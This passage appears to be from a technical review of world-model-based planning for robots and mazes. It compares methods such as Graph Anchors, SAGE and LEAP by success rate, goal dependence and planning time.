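The upper planner succeeded on 83% of the longest maze routes when it searched over the short codes, but on only 37% when it searched over ordinary actions strung together. The long-range model also reduced the accumulation of errors. It needs one step to predict two seconds ahead on robot data, while the ordinary model needs up to 16. The ordinary model was more accurate for predictions up to about one second ahead, and the long-range model was more accurate from about one and a half seconds.

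The two-level planner used as little as a third as much computation as the ordinary one, and it contains no policy. It still depends on the recordings, because it searches only codes within the range that occurred in training. A goal that requires an unusual stretch of movement could need a code outside that range.

### Following recorded routes

Sakib and colleagues' planner, Graph Anchors, finds nearer targets without training anything. It stores one recorded frame for every five steps and links frames that follow each other in a recording or that come from different recordings but look nearly the same. It then finds the shortest path to the goal and aims at a frame a few links along it. LeWorldModel and the cross-entropy method stay the same, but the planner now scores a plan by how close it ever gets to the target instead of by where it ends.

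| Task | LeWorldModel | With Graph Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 75 steps | 31% | 93% |
| Medium maze, 200 steps | 13% | 85% |
| Large maze, 400 steps | 8% | 87% |
| Push-T, 150 steps | 5% | 71% |

In the medium maze, the nearer target accounted for almost the whole gain. It raised success from 12% to 85% with the original scoring rule, while the new scoring rule with the distant goal reached only 9%. The graph can also link different recordings. When the start and goal came from different held-out recordings, success in the medium maze was 95% with the graph and 39% with LeWorldModel alone. Removing the links between recordings reduced success on the 200-step goals from 86% to 6%.

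Push-T needs an extra rule because a link between two recordings can join frames in which the block is in slightly different places, with no recorded push that would move it from one to the other. In tasks with contact, Graph Anchors therefore counts such links as three times as long and picks closer targets. Success on Push-T was only 30% with the navigation settings. In one run in the large maze, success was 76% with the navigation settings but 13% with the contact settings. Someone therefore has to know whether a task involves contact to choose the right settings.

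The method also needs recordings along the route. It handles long distances and unseen pairings well, but if no recording comes close to the goal arrangement, the graph contains no suitable frame to aim at.

### Learned subgoals and better guesses

*SAGE* (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, 2026) trains one network to generate a subgoal between the current state and the goal, and another to propose actions for reaching it. LeWorldModel scores the proposals by how close they come to the subgoal, and the cross-entropy method refines them. The table shows success rates (%) on goals 150 steps away, with each part switched on or off.

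| Candidate actions | Target for the score | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Final goal | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| Random | Subgoal | 58.7 | 51.3 |
| Learned, for the subgoal | Final goal | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Learned, for the subgoal | None (no search) | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Learned, for the subgoal | Subgoal | 64.7 | 67.3 |

On Push-T, nearly all the improvement came from the nearer target, and random candidates were almost good enough. So the planner failed at this distance mainly because of the score. On Cube, better candidates mattered more. The learned actions did not work well on either task without using the world model to check them.

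SAGE also succeeded on 48.7% and 58.0% of full episodes in two sets of LIBERO tasks, where LeWorldModel's own planner never succeeded. But the gain depends on the world model. With DINO-WM, SAGE raised success on 150-step goals from 22.7% to 88.0% on Cube but only from 1.3% to 8.7% on Push-T.

Another option is to give the nearby targets to a goal-conditioned policy, which then has to make only short trips and needs no search over actions. Sakib and colleagues tried this with waypoints from their own graph and from two earlier graph methods. The policies reached at most 21% of the goals in the medium maze and 17% in the large one.

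These results probably understate what the combination can do. Sakib and colleagues gave the policies little training, and behaviour cloning without waypoints reached 51% in the medium maze. They attribute the failures partly to the policies being unable to carry out the moves. Waypoints shorten the distance to each target, but the policy must still be able to reach it.

### Whether the dependence on training goals returns

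Several of these systems now contain a learned component that takes the goal as an input, the same feature that made policies unreliable on new goals.

| Method | Component that takes the goal | Goals it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level planning | None | None |
| Graph Anchors | None | None |
| RC-aux | Reachability estimate | States from the same trajectory, with all others labelled unreachable |
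| VPFlow | Value function and policy | Later states on the same trajectory, for the value function |
| LEAP | First guess at the actions | Goals from recorded expert trajectories |
| SAGE | Subgoal generator and action proposals | Later states on the same trajectory |

How much this matters depends on what the component does. A bad proposal mostly wastes computation, because the search can still reject it based on the world model's score. Adding some random candidates would give the search alternatives to bad proposals. LEAP is more vulnerable to a bad starting point because it only improves its plans locally, and on Cube it starts from a single guess. If that guess is far off for a new goal, the search may never reach a good plan.

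A bad subgoal or value is more serious, because it changes the score itself. If SAGE's generator places a subgoal on the wrong side of a wall, the planner will search for the best way to get there, and more search won't correct the mistake. VPFlow has the same weakness, since its value function scores every plan.

SAGE also needs the number of steps to the goal. In the tests, this number comes from the recording that supplied the goal, but for a truly new goal it is unknown. Sakib and colleagues tested another planner that needs this number and retrieves a matching stretch of a recording. When the number was wrong by a factor of two to three, the planner's success rate in the medium maze fell from 80% to 11%. SAGE may be less sensitive to such errors because it generates its subgoals instead of retrieving them.

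The published results give little evidence of how serious the dependence is. The tests of LEAP and SAGE take the start and goal from the same recording, 25 to 150 steps apart, so they mostly test distance. Sakib and colleagues tested unseen pairings by taking the start and goal from different recordings, but the method that did well has no goal-conditioned component. A direct test would run SAGE or VPFlow on unfamiliar combinations such as those in AnyGoal.

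These components also reintroduce the limits of a goal space. A user who wants the point to stay off a strip of floor could add a penalty to the world model's score, but the learned component would still produce candidate routes across the strip.

### How long planning takes

Planning times in 2026 range from a fraction of a second to minutes, depending mainly on the size of the world model. The measurements below come from different machines, so only the large differences are meaningful.

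| Planner | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Scoring 1,024 plans once | 0.035 s |
| DINO-WM | Scoring 512 plans once | 4.5 s |
| LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method | All planning in one trial, average of four tasks | 1.20 s |
| LEAP | The same | 1.28 s |
| LePlanner | All planning and encoding in one Push-T trial | 0.35 s |
| Gradient search with the Adam optimiser | The same | 13.7 s |

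With 30 rounds of scoring, LeWorldModel would take about a second per plan and DINO-WM more than two minutes. Graph Anchors adds about 0.065 seconds to each decision. It also takes 51 seconds to build the graph for the medium maze and about 0.09 seconds to find the paths to each new goal.

The last two rows come from Chen's comparison of complete planners on 16 Push-T scenes. LePlanner, a learned network that refines plans using LeWorldModel's predictions, solved all 16. Adam solved 7 and took almost 40 times as long. LePlanner's training also discourages actions unlike those in the data, so its success may come as much from avoiding bad plans as from speed. Chen couldn't rule out that the scenes had appeared in the released models' training data.

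LEAP takes 1.28 seconds to plan about 21 actions, or 61 milliseconds per action. The goal-conditioned policy in the two-room task needed 0.6 milliseconds per action. On average, LEAP could keep up with a robot that acts ten times a second, but the robot would have to wait about a second before its first move.
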